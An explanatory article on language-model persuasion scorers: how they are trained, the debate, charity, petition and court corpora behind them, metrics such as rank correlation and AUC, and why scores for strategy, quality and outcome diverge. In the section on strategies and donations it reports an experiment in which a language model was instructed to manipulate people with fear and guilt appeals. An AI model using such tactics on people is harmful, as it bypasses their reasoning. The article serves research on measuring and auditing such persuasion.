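# Using language-model persuasion scores across debates, charity appeals and petitions

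## What a persuasion score is and what texts it comes from

A persuasion scorer is any model that gives a text a number or a label for how persuasive it is, how good its argument is, or which means of persuasion it uses. Researchers use them to rank arguments, help people improve their writing and track changes in political language over decades. Most of the human judgements behind the scores come from debates and online arguments, where people dispute a question. The same scorers are also used on charity appeals, petitions and requests for help, whose readers decide whether to give, sign or lend.

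Take three invented texts.

- A debate argument: "Cities should close their centres to private cars, because exhaust fumes cause asthma and less traffic would mean fewer sick children."
- A charity appeal: "Amina is six and walks two hours a day for water; your $12 would pay for her family's clean water this month."
- A petition sentence: "It is a disgrace that the council closed our only library without asking the people who depend on it."

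Three common types of scorer might return something like the following. The values are as invented as the texts, but the scales are real.

| Text | Causal (0–1) | Empirical (0–1) | Emotional (0–1) | Moral (0–1) | Argument quality (0–1) | Prompted judge (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate argument | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 6 |
| Charity appeal | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 7 |
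| Petition sentence | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 5 |

The petition sentence scores high on moral appeal and low on quality. Both scores can be right, because the sentence condemns somebody but would make a weak argument in a speech. The table has no column for whether a reader changed their mind, gave $12 or signed the petition.

### How a scorer is made

A trained classifier is a language model whose weights have been adjusted using labelled examples of the scoring task. Here the term covers models that output a number as well as those that output a class. The quality column follows *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019). Gretz's team at IBM paid contributors to write short arguments for and against 71 controversial proposals, such as abolishing capital punishment. For each argument, ten crowd workers then answered yes or no to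 whether they would recommend that a friend use it as it stands in a speech on that side, whatever their own opinion.

The label is the total weight of the workers who answered yes divided by the total weight of all ten. Each worker's weight is a measure of reliability, based on how often that worker agrees with others. With equal weights, seven yes answers give 0.7. An argument against payday loans, "the interest rates are too high and trap people in debt", scored 1, while another on the same topic, "i think the same as you, they should ban", scored 0.09.

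The next step is fine-tuning, which means further training a model that has already learned general patterns of language from a great deal of text. Gretz and colleagues used BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT turns an argument into a long list of numbers, and an added layer turns that list into a single number between 0 and 1. The training program adjusts the model's weights in small steps to reduce the average squared difference between this output and the label. The team made five passes through the arguments on 49 topics, used 7 other topics to choose settings, and kept another 15 for the test. Once trained, the model can score texts that have no labels.

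That number is an estimate of what those crowd workers would have answered. Given the appeal about Amina, the model still estimates how many of them would recommend the text for a speech, although that question doesn't suit an appeal. The model also learns anything else that helps it predict the label, including shortcuts. These are features, such as length or topic words, that predict the label in one corpus (a collection of texts gathered and labelled in one way) but aren't part of what the label means.

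Language models can also write and label the training texts, with people mainly checking the result. Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) built the model used for the four strategy columns this way, as described in *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*. Pairs of language-model agents debated 146 disputed topics, under instructions to use or avoid one strategy at a time, and produced 11,420 arguments. Five copies of GPT-4o, each playing a person of a given age, education and party, rated every argument from 1 (definitely not using the strategy) to 5 (definitely using it). The team averaged the five ratings, subtracted 1 and divided by 4, so that a mean of 4.2 became 0.8. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to reproduce these scores.

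A prompted judge is a general language model that receives a text and a request in words, with no training on the task. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) asked models for a persuasiveness score from 1 to 10. In some versions they also supplied the post that the message answered, or asked for a short explanation. They scored messages one at a time because the models, when shown two together, tended to pick the second regardless of content. A prompted judge is easy to set up and works on any text. But a 7 from it isn't tied to any group of readers, whereas a 0.7 from the IBM model at least refers to a known question and a known group of people.

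The two methods can also be combined. In one variant, Labruna and colleagues prompted a model for six scores, one per persuasion strategy, and trained a small network to make a prediction from them.

### Strategy label, quality rating, outcome

Each persuasion score is based on one of three kinds of target, and these differ often enough that a scorer for one can't readily replace a scorer for another.

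A strategy label records that a text uses a particular means of persuasion, whether or not it works. Ji and colleagues define four strategies. A causal argument explains or predicts the consequences of an action. An empirical argument relies on evidence such as statistics, examples or citations. An emotional argument uses language that expresses or stirs feeling, and a moral argument appeals to ideas of right, wrong and duty. Other corpora define their labels differently, even when the names are similar. According to Ji and colleagues, a corpus of fallacies from US presidential debates uses "appeal to emotion" to mean needless emotional language that exploits the audience, so the label itself criticizes the text. *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) studies conversations about giving to charity. Its "emotion appeal" label covers telling stories and arousing empathy, anger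 or guilt, and implies no criticism.

A quality rating is a reader's judgement of how good or convincing an argument is. The IBM labels are quality ratings, and so are the labels in *Which argument is more convincing?* (Habernal and Gurevych, 2016). Habernal and Gurevych showed crowd workers two arguments on the same side of a question and asked which was more convincing, allowing ties. They reasoned that comparing two arguments is less subjective than scoring one alone. They later converted the pairwise choices into a ranking of all the arguments on a topic. They told workers to be objective and not to express their own position, which makes the data cleaner but means the workers were judging how well an argument would persuade someone else.

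An outcome is what the audience did or came to believe. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, took their outcomes from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose view has shifted replies with a delta sign (Δ), so the label comes from the person the argument was meant to persuade. A delta can mean less than a full change of mind, however. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes full reversals of opinion from qualified positions and from concessions that the other side made good points.

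Some studies look at what people do. Wang and colleagues recorded how much of their pay participants chose to donate. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Moral Emotions Shape Political Participation?*, studied petition signatures and social media shares. Research on persuasion by language models also varies in what it measures. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares eight measures, of which four score belief change, two score the argument and two score behaviour.

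Court decisions are a less obvious measure of persuasion, because a side can win when the law favours it, however its lawyer spoke. *Echoes of power* (2011) released transcripts of oral arguments before the US Supreme Court for research on how differences in power affect language. *Tracing Linguistic Relations in Winning and Losing Sides of Explicit Opposing Groups* (2017) counts 50,389 exchanges between justices and lawyers in the data, which also include the justices' final votes. *What Changed Your Mind* (2020) used the transcripts for a persuasion task, predicting from the exchanges which side will win. Sudharsan and Pacheco (2025), in *Cross-Domain Persuasion Detection with Argumentative Features*, likewise treat Supreme Court and social-media arguments as two domains of persuasion.

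### The corpora

| Corpus | Size | Kind of text | Who judged | What the label records | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg | 16,081 pairs from 1,052 arguments, 32 topics | Posts on two debate websites | Five crowd workers per pair | Quality: which argument convinces more | Habernal and Gurevych |
| IBM-Rank-30k | 30,497 arguments, 71 topics | Arguments of 35–210 characters, written for pay | Ten crowd workers per argument | Quality: fit for use in a speech | Gretz and colleagues |
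| Change My View (Winning Arguments) | 20,626 discussions; 4,263 matched pairs of replies | Replies to a stated opinion | The person who posted the opinion | Outcome: a delta or none | Tan and colleagues |
| Supreme Court oral arguments | 50,389 exchanges | Speech between lawyers and justices | The justices, by vote | Outcome: which side won | *What Changed Your Mind* |
| Presidential-debate fallacies | Not stated | Candidates' arguments | Human annotators | Strategy: type of fallacy | Ji and colleagues |
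| Anthropic's persuasion data | 3,939 samples | A claim and an argument by a person or a model | Readers, about themselves | Outcome: agreement from 1 to 7, before and after reading | Labruna and colleagues |
| PersuasionForGood | 1,017 dialogues, 300 of them coded | Typed chats about giving to Save the Children | Research assistants; the participants | Strategy: ten types. Outcome: sum donated | Wang and colleagues |
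| Pizza and borrowing requests | Not stated | Requests to strangers | Human annotators | Strategy, such as giving evidence | Ji and colleagues |
| Petition sentences | Nearly 50,000 each in Korean and English | Online petitions | A fine-tuned language model | Strategy: moral emotion expressed | Kim and colleagues |

Tan and colleagues paired each reply that won a delta with a losing reply from the same discussion, choosing the one whose opening message shared the most vocabulary with the winner. This keeps the subject roughly constant, but it makes exactly half the replies winners, which is far from the forum's real rate. In PersuasionForGood, one participant tried to persuade another to donate, and each then privately entered an amount, up to their whole payment for the task. About 54% of those asked to donate gave something. PersuasionForGood is the only corpus in the table that labels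 both the strategies in the text and what the listener did.

Later papers describe several of these collections differently from the papers that introduced them. Ji and colleagues report 9,111 pairs in UKPConvArg and name a different second website. They cite another 2016 paper by Habernal and Gurevych, so they may have used a different release. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, describe the IBM corpus as 14,003 items with expert quality ratings and pairwise comparisons, although crowd workers rated its arguments individually. Their count is close to that of an earlier IBM set of argument pairs, which Gretz and colleagues put at 14,000 before cleaning.

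Ji and colleagues say the roughly 5,300 single arguments in that earlier IBM collection come from Reddit, but *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), which introduced the collection, reports gathering them from contributors. Ji and colleagues also list the petition labels among human annotations, while Kim and colleagues say a fine-tuned language model produced them. These errors affect how readers interpret a score. Someone who mistakes the IBM labels for expert ratings will read 0.7 as expert approval, when it means that roughly seven in ten crowd workers approved.

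### Rank correlation, F1 and AUC

Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) measures how closely two rankings of the same texts agree, from −1 for exact reversal through 0 for no relation to 1 for the same order. If readers rank four appeals A, B, C, D and a scorer ranks them A, C, B, D, the rank correlation is 0.8. On the 15 topics that Gretz and colleagues held back, their best model's scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the weighted labels, compared with 0.22 for argument length alone. When they split the ten workers at random into two groups of five, the two sets of labels correlated at only 0.36. The full labels use twice as many votes, so they are steadier than those from five workers, but they are still noisy.

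F1 suits yes-or-no labels. It combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are true cases) with recall (the share of true cases that the scorer flags). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If eight sentences in a petition appeal to emotion and a scorer flags five sentences, four of them correctly, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62.

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive text scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If two successful petitions score 0.9 and 0.4 and two failed ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the successful petition scores higher in three of the four pairings, and the AUC is 0.75. Tan and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.54 when they used only the wording of the original post to predict whether anyone would change the poster's mind.

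## Deciding what the score should predict

A charity that wants to know which of two draft appeals will raise more money needs a prediction of what people will do. A historian who wants to know whether politicians cite evidence less than they used to needs strategy labels, and a teacher who wants to know which of thirty essays argue best needs quality ratings. A campaign that hopes to win voters over to a policy needs a prediction of how opinions will change. Any of them could get plausible numbers from a persuasion scorer, even if those numbers don't measure what they need.

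The choice matters because a text that does well on one of these measures may not do well on the others. The links between them are weak or uncertain, and much of the evidence for this dates from 2025 and 2026.

### Strategies and donations

The charity chats in PersuasionForGood allow a direct check because the corpus records what each listener gave. Wang and colleagues had tested ten strategies on part of the corpus and found that only one, information about donating, was associated with giving. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) extended the test to all 1,017 conversations. They listed 41 strategies in 11 categories, with nine further labels for turns that only keep the conversation going, such as greetings. Three open models (Qwen3, Mistral Small 3.2 and Phi-4) each labelled all 10,600 of the persuaders' turns. For each turn, the model read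 up to five earlier turns, chose a category and then chose one strategy within it.

The labels are usable but rough. An expert reviewed 100 of them and accepted 84, and all three models chose the same label for only 34% of turns.

Petrova and colleagues first compared conversations that contained a given category with those that didn't. Because testing many categories produces some differences by chance, they required stronger evidence from each test, and no category met that standard. They then fitted a logistic regression to estimate the probability that the listener donates from the presence or absence of each of the nine most common categories. Its pseudo R-squared was 0.015.

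Pseudo R-squared compares two sets of predictions for the same people:

pseudo R² = 1 − ln L(model) ÷ ln L(base rate)

L is the probability that a set of predictions assigns to all the listeners' actual decisions. The base-rate predictions ignore strategy and give every listener the same 53.6% chance of donating, because 545 of the 1,017 listeners donated. A pseudo R-squared of 0 means that the strategies add nothing to these predictions, and 1 means that the model predicted every decision correctly and with certainty. The logarithm of L is about −702 for the base-rate predictions, and a pseudo R-squared of 0.015 raises it to about −692. This raises the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to each listener's actual decision from 50.1% to 50.6%.

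This statistic usually runs lower than the ordinary R-squared, so a value of 0.015 doesn't mean that the score explains 1.5% of the variance. The AUC is 0.58, which is only a little better than guessing.

The pseudo R-squared stayed between 0.011 and 0.016 whichever of the three models supplied the labels, so one model's quirks can't explain the weak result, though errors common to all three might. A more serious worry is that a count of categories captures little. The average conversation used more than four strategies, and 72% of conversations included appeals to norms, morality and values. Recording that a conversation included such an appeal doesn't show how well the persuader made it, or when.

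Two individual strategies did stand out. Listeners donated in 32.7% of the 104 conversations that contained guilt induction and in 56.0% of the others, a gap of about 23 percentage points. The gap was almost the same with the other two annotators' labels, even though all three agreed on only 16 guilt conversations. Reciprocity, in which the persuader offers something in return, had the most robust positive correlation with donating. Listeners donated in 72.2% of conversations with it and 52.2% of those without it. That gap shrank to 10 points with Phi-4's labels and to 6 points with Mistral's, which wasn't statistically significant.

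These are associations rather than demonstrated effects, because nobody assigned persuaders at random to use guilt. They chose their words in response to the listener, and a persuader who senses a refusal coming may try guilt as a last resort, in which case the refusal caused the guilt. The timing fits this account. When guilt first appeared early in a conversation, 46% of listeners gave, compared with 34% when it first appeared in the middle and 16% when it first appeared late. Only the late group differed significantly from conversations without guilt.

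Reciprocity has the same problem in the other direction. Petrova and colleagues give the example "Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself", which sounds like a reply to someone who has just agreed to donate.

The listeners' replies predicted donations better than the strategies did. Adding the tone of those replies and the interest they showed raised the pseudo R-squared to 0.082. But the replies partly reflect a decision the listener is already making, and someone drafting an appeal doesn't have them. So a charity can conclude that a high score for some category of strategy is a poor reason to expect a donation, but not that cutting guilt from its letters would raise the donation rate by 23 points.

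In a review of 1,149 studies comparing versions of a message, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) similarly concluded that 30 design choices, such as whether to tell a story or present both sides, make little difference to persuasiveness.

An experiment at Google DeepMind partly addresses the problem of cause and effect by assigning participants at random. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who either discussed a question with a language model or read about it on flip cards. Two versions of the model had the same hidden goal, but only one was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

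In the conversations about public policy, a prompted judge found at least one of these manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the instructed model's replies and 8.8% of the other version's. Both versions changed more beliefs than the flip cards did and led more people to say they would sign a petition. The two versions did not differ significantly on either measure, even though the instructed model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often. Fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while disparaging other groups was associated with more change in belief. Those correlations are exploratory, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct them for the number of comparisons.

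### Sharing a petition and signing it

"Action" is still too broad a target. An online petition can attract likes, reposts and signatures, and language associated with one of these may not be associated with another.

*Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media* (Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2025) examined 24,785 petitions from Change.org and the 1,286,442 posts on X that linked to them. A classifier scored each post for moral outrage, meaning anger and disgust at a perceived wrong. Another model scored language about goals and action, and word lists picked out group identity ("we", "us") and concern for others. The researchers combined the scores of all the posts about each petition and compared them with the responses. In the table, a figure above 1 means that more of this language was associated with more of the response, and 1 means no relation.

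| Language in the posts | Likes | Reposts | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral outrage | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Goals and action | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.12 |
| Group identity | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Concern for others | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.16 |

Petitions with more outrage were shared more but did not collect more signatures, and the other three kinds of language showed roughly the reverse. But widely shared petitions also collected more signatures, so outrage may bring in some signatures indirectly by spreading the petition. Leach and colleagues estimate a small gain of this kind (1.03). Among petitions with equal numbers of reposts, those with more outrage had slightly fewer signatures (0.98).

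These findings are all correlational. Causes that make people angry probably differ from other causes in more than the anger, although the results changed little when the team accounted for the petitions' wording. The scores also describe the posts, not the petitions, and many signatories may never have seen a post on X. Even so, it would be a mistake to pick a scorer because it predicts shares and then use it to find the petition that people will sign. Such a scorer would probably give a high score to the angry sentence about the closed library, and there is no evidence in these data that the anger would attract more signatures.

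Kim and colleagues also separated signing from sharing on social media, using Korean and British petitions. They called signing "general support" and sharing "active support", whereas Leach and colleagues regard signing as the more effortful act. A label like "engagement" or "active support" can mean opposite things in two papers, so a user has to look up what the researchers counted.

Kim and colleagues found that petitions expressing concern for others' suffering tended to get more signatures and shares, while those expressing self-conscious emotions, such as shame and guilt, tended to get fewer. Condemnation of others, the most common moral emotion in the petitions, divided the audience. Petitions expressing praise tended to be shared more in Korea and less in the UK. A single score for "moral" or "emotional" language combines all of these, so it can predict almost nothing even when its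 components are predictive. Florida International University reports from research on 45,377 Change.org petitions that the least-signed quarter contained many more moral cues.

### Ratings of a text and its effect

Quality ratings seem closer to persuasion than strategy labels do, since a rater at least considers whether the argument works. But the rater is usually guessing how someone else would react. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), crowd workers judged whether arguments could change the mind of the person who had posted an opinion, and the paper acknowledges that they "can only speculate".

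Professional experience doesn't seem to help people predict which messages will persuade. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), people who work for campaigns, pollsters and advocacy groups predicted the effects of 172 campaign messages no better than the public did. Language models do poorly too. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models' judgements with posters' own reports of whether they had changed their views. Agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

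*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments that varied the emotional language and personality of a chatbot asking for charity donations. The changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot and how much empathy they saw in it or felt themselves, but had no consistent effect on what they gave.

When a study reports that ratings correlate with behaviour, the correlation may hold across readers but not across texts. Suppose three people read appeal A, rate it 4, 6 and 8, and give $1, $3 and $5. Three others read appeal B, rate it 3, 5 and 7, and give $2, $4 and $6. Across the six readers, ratings and donations have a rank correlation of 0.83, because the people who rate each appeal higher also give more. But A has the higher average rating (6 against 5), while B raises more money (an average of $4 per reader against $3). A charity that chose by rating would choose A and raise less money.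 To pick between texts, it needs evidence that texts with higher scores do better.

### Changed opinions and actions

Data on changed opinions are more useful than ratings because the readers are reporting on themselves. The evidence conflicts on whether changed opinions can stand in for action.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. Some participants talked for about seven minutes with a language model that tried to get them to sign a real petition, while a comparison group talked with a model about a neutral topic. Participants rated their support for the petition before and after the conversation, and then had the chance to sign it with their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment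 and 19.7 in the second.

The team then checked whether the versions that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. How much participants said they had learned correlated strongly with attitude change (0.87 and 0.85) but had little correlation with signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

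Giving people facts and evidence about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support for the petition but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised them by 23.7. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. That makes sense, since supporters have little room to become more supportive but may not have signed yet.

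A much larger body of research suggests the opposite. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, a 2021 review by O'Keefe, compared effects within 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

The newer result is weaker evidence against that conclusion than it may seem, because correlations based on 15 and 8 points are very imprecise. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The eight strategies also differed fairly little in the signatures they gained, which left less variation for attitudes to predict. Some of them, such as making a plan, aim directly at action and needn't change anyone's opinion. O'Keefe's review may cover more ordinary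 messages.

Opinion change seems a reasonable provisional guide for comparing similar messages for similar readers. It is a bad guide when most readers already agree, which must be common among the people who receive a charity's letters. Researchers should measure the action where they can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured real donations to charity and found that the share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher for a language model than for professional fundraisers.

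### When a strategy label is enough

The developer of a strategy detector could fairly reply that no one claimed it would predict donations. The labels from Ji and colleagues' model would be just as correct if emotional appeals turned out not to raise money.

That reply is right, and for some purposes the labels are all a user needs. The historian is asking what politicians say, not whether it works. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that a manipulative tactic wrongs people by trying to bypass their reasoning, even if it fails, so a count of such tactics is worth having before a company releases a model. The same count can't show that the tactics changed anyone's behaviour. This difference matters legally because Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

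Problems usually start when a user averages the detector's four strategy scores, labels the result "persuasiveness" and sends out the highest-scoring appeal. The user is then treating the average as a prediction of an outcome, and accurate strategy labels don't show that the prediction is accurate. Strategy scores can be used as inputs to a model that predicts donations, but that model has to be trained on donation data and tested separately. Changing the question put to a prompted judge doesn't remove the need for testing. Labruna and colleagues asked models to state how many dollars a listener had given, which is the right target, but the answers could still be inaccurate.

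The table matches some common uses to the target each one needs, and to the evidence that would show whether a scorer predicts it.

| Use | Target | Evidence to check the score against |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking how political language changes | Strategy label | People's labels on speeches from the same periods |
| Screening a chatbot for manipulative tactics | Strategy label | People's labels on the chatbot's replies |
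| Assessing harm from manipulation | Outcome: belief or behaviour, and the resulting harm | Changes against a comparison group, and who lost by them |
| Giving feedback on student arguments | Quality rating | Teachers' ratings of similar essays |
| Winning people over to a policy | Outcome: opinion | Readers' own opinions before and after |
| Choosing a charity appeal | Outcome: donation | Money given per person who received each appeal |
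| Spreading word of a petition | Outcome: share | Shares per person who saw it |
| Filling a petition | Outcome: signature | Signatures per person who saw it |

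## How a debate speech differs from a request for money or a signature

A scorer can predict the right target in debates and still fail on appeals, because the two kinds of text are meant to get different responses. For example, in one text about clean water, a speaker tells an audience that the government should pay for more wells abroad, while in another, a charity asks the reader for $12. The texts share a subject and much of their vocabulary, but they differ on six features that a user can check before running any scorer.

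| Feature | Debate argument | Charity appeal | Petition | Request for a loan or a pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Present or expected | Usually none | None in the text, though its target may resist | None |
| What it asks for | Belief, or a vote for one side | Money | A signature, and action by the target | Money or goods from a stranger |
| Cost of saying yes | Very little | The sum given | A minute or so, and a name on record | The sum, and the risk of losing it |
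| Audience | People who came for an argument | Often people who didn't ask for the letter | Signers, and the official or company addressed | People who chose to read requests |
| Length and turns | A short text or speech, often with replies | One letter, or a chat | One text, often 200 words or so | One post, perhaps with questions |
| Evidence that counts | Statistics, studies, consequences | Proof that the charity is honest and the money arrives | Facts about the grievance | Proof that the asker is in need, or will repay |

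Real collections often differ from these typical cases. On Change My View, the poster has asked for counterarguments and loses only a little pride by accepting one. In PersuasionForGood's chats, the persuader can answer an objection, which isn't possible in a letter. Filling in a new column for the texts at hand is safer than relying on the name of the genre.

Petitions can be too long for a scorer to read in full. The longest arguments in IBM-Rank-30k are about 35 words, while a typical Change.org petition has around 200. The RoBERTa model that Gong and colleagues trained for *Persuasion Index* reads only the first 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 100 English words. A scorer with that limit would read only the first half of a typical petition and might miss the request for a signature.

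"Evidence" can also mean different things here. Gong's team detects it by looking for numbers, percentages, units, cited sources, and the names of people, organisations and places. The invented appeal about Amina would therefore earn evidence points for "Amina" and "$12", although neither gives a donor any reason to trust the charity. Similarly, national statistics on poverty won't do much to help someone get a loan from a stranger, but a payslip might.

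According to Gong and colleagues, studies of altruistic requests, crowdfunding and charitable giving focus on social and relational strategies, while studies that analyse arguments automatically focus on logic and structure. The choice of labels for pizza and loan requests also mostly reflects what researchers expected to matter, rather than what makes these requests succeed.

### Careful readers and hurried ones

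*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) gives a well-known explanation of why a text persuades some readers and not others. "Elaboration" is how carefully a person thinks about the arguments in a message. People who are both motivated and able to think carefully judge the message mainly by its arguments, which is called the central route to persuasion. People who lack either the motivation or the ability rely more on cues such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments, which is called the peripheral route.

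Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a tax reform proposed by the Treasury secretary. One citizen recalculates their own taxes under the new rules, while another agrees because the secretary seems credible. Most people fall somewhere in between. Opinions formed by careful thought should last longer and predict behaviour better than opinions based on the secretary's apparent credibility.

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested the main idea on 145 students. Each student heard a recorded case for making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. Half believed the exam might start the next year, and half believed it would start in ten years, long after they had left. The strong version of the case used statistics and other data, while the weak one relied on quotations, opinions and examples, such as a friend of the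 author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job. The researchers attributed the case either to a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school.

Argument quality made more difference when the exam was close. The source's expertise made more difference when the exam was ten years away, and only students in that group agreed significantly more with the expert source than with the high-school class.

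Whether people weigh arguments or respond to cues depends on their own motivation and ability, not on whether they are judging a debate or reading a charity appeal. A donor whose sister has the disease in question may read every line of the letter, while a crowd worker paid to compare two arguments about plastic bottles has nothing at stake. Petty and colleagues also measured only attitudes, so their experiment doesn't show what makes people give or sign.

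Building a scorer on this theory poses a deeper problem, because Petty and Cacioppo define a strong argument as one that produces mostly favourable thoughts when people are told to think about it. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) discusses O'Keefe's objection that if a supposedly strong argument fails to persuade careful readers, a researcher can always decide that it wasn't strong. A developer therefore can't use the theory to choose which words to count, and someone still has to ask readers what they think.

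Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe how people may learn from experience that longer messages tend to be stronger, and then treat length as a sign of strength. They cite an experiment in which people who seemed to follow such rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. So a scorer can use length as a shortcut, but length can also influence hurried readers. Whether it helps a letter that people didn't ask for is a separate question.

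### Settling a question and deciding what to do

Douglas Walton, a philosopher of argument, starts from the purpose of the exchange rather than the reader's state of mind. In *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, he distinguishes seven types of dialogue by their starting situation, the participants' goals and the goal of the exchange as a whole. Three of these types matter most for comparing a debate speech with a request for money or a signature.

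- In a persuasion dialogue, two sides disagree about whether a claim is true, and each argues from premises that the other accepts.
- In a deliberation, people face a practical choice and look for the best course of action.
- In a negotiation, their interests conflict and they look for a settlement that both can live with.

*Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) treats a debate as a mixture of persuasion and quarrel in which the speakers want to win over a third party. It also notes that a commitment in a negotiation is a concession of goods or services, while a commitment in a persuasion dialogue is an acceptance that something is true.

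A charity appeal doesn't fit any of Walton's dialogue types exactly. The reader has to decide what to do, as in a deliberation, but Walton expects the parties to a deliberation to share their information, and few charities volunteer reasons not to donate. An offer to match a donation is closer to negotiation. Walton says the types are ideal models that real conversations may not match.

Users can ask of any text whether it would have succeeded if the reader had accepted every claim in it. A debate argument largely would have, but a charity appeal might not, because a donor can agree that no six-year-old should walk two hours for water and still keep the $12. This may be part of why facts and evidence did more to raise people's support for a petition than to get them to sign it in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

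Walton also explains why having opponents should affect how people write. A speaker who can't defend a claim in front of an audience looks weak, so it helps to answer objections early. Debate corpora show little sign of this, however. Gong's team built a detector for passages that acknowledge and rebut an opposing view, and its scores were nearly constant across UKPConvArg. Either people posting on debate websites seldom rebut anyone, or word lists often miss the rebuttals.

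### The same features in four corpora

The Persuasion Index offers a more direct comparison, because Gong and colleagues fitted the same 15 rhetorical dimensions to four corpora. Word lists and simple rules detect 55 features, such as causal connectives ("because", "therefore") or cited sources. Many features get a score of 1 − e^(−0.5r), where r is the number of matches per 100 tokens, so two matches per 100 tokens give 0.63 and each further match adds less. Averaging the feature scores in each dimension gives 15 scores per text.

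A logistic regression then estimates how each dimension relates to success. For UKPConvArg and the IBM corpus, it uses the difference between two arguments to predict which one the judges preferred. For Change My View, it predicts whether a reply won a delta, and for Anthropic's data, whether a reader's agreement rose by more than one point. The table gives five of the dimensions, with an asterisk on coefficients that differ from zero at the 5% level.

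| Dimension | UKPConvArg | IBM | Change My View | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and cohesion | 0.49* | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Evidence | 0.49* | 0.14* | 0.15* | −0.03 |
| Sentiment | 0.26* | 0.22* | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Engagement | −0.14* | −0.27* | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Commitment | 0.18* | −0.18* | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Pseudo R² for all dimensions | 0.178 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.009 |

With a coefficient of 0.49, a one-standard-deviation increase in a dimension multiplies the odds of success by 1.63, which raises a 50% chance to 62%. A coefficient of 0.15 raises it to 54%.

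Logic and cohesion is strongly related to success in UKPConvArg but has no detectable relation to it in the other three datasets. The relation between evidence and success is more consistent across datasets. Its coefficient on the IBM data (0.135) is almost the same as on Change My View (0.148), though less precisely estimated, so Gong and colleagues' description of it as weakening there is doubtful. The relation disappears in Anthropic's data.

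Even the strong result for logic calls for some caution, because much of the logic coefficient may reflect text length and other features that accompany it. The other dimensions together predict about 93% of the variation in the logic score, partly because longer texts contain more connectives. When Gong's team removed the logic features from the full 55-feature model, its AUC on UKPConvArg stayed at 0.86, but removing length alone lowered it by 0.028.

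The engagement dimension counts "you" and "we", questions, imagery and references to people, all common in fundraising letters. In the two corpora where crowd workers chose between arguments, higher engagement was associated with losing. A scorer trained on such choices could mark an appeal down just for addressing its reader, which may contribute to the weaker results of a debate-trained classifier on requests. Gong and colleagues warn that these counts are a poor measure of whether a story absorbs its readers.

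Commitment covers statements like "I have already pledged", which show that the speaker has contributed something. Of these dimensions, it may be the closest to what a lender wants to know about a borrower. In two corpora of debate arguments, its coefficient is positive in one and negative in the other.

Coefficients also vary widely within a single corpus. In UKPConvArg, the coefficient for evidence reaches 1.48 on banning plastic water bottles. Specificity has a negative coefficient overall (−0.31) but a positive one (0.76) on whether people should put themselves or the common good first. Each topic has far fewer pairs than the whole corpus, so the topic-level figures are rough. Still, they suggest that "debate" is too broad a category to predict which features will matter.

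None of this establishes how debates differ from requests, because all four corpora contain arguments. Gong and colleagues list crowdfunding among the settings they evaluated, but none of the four corpora comes from it.

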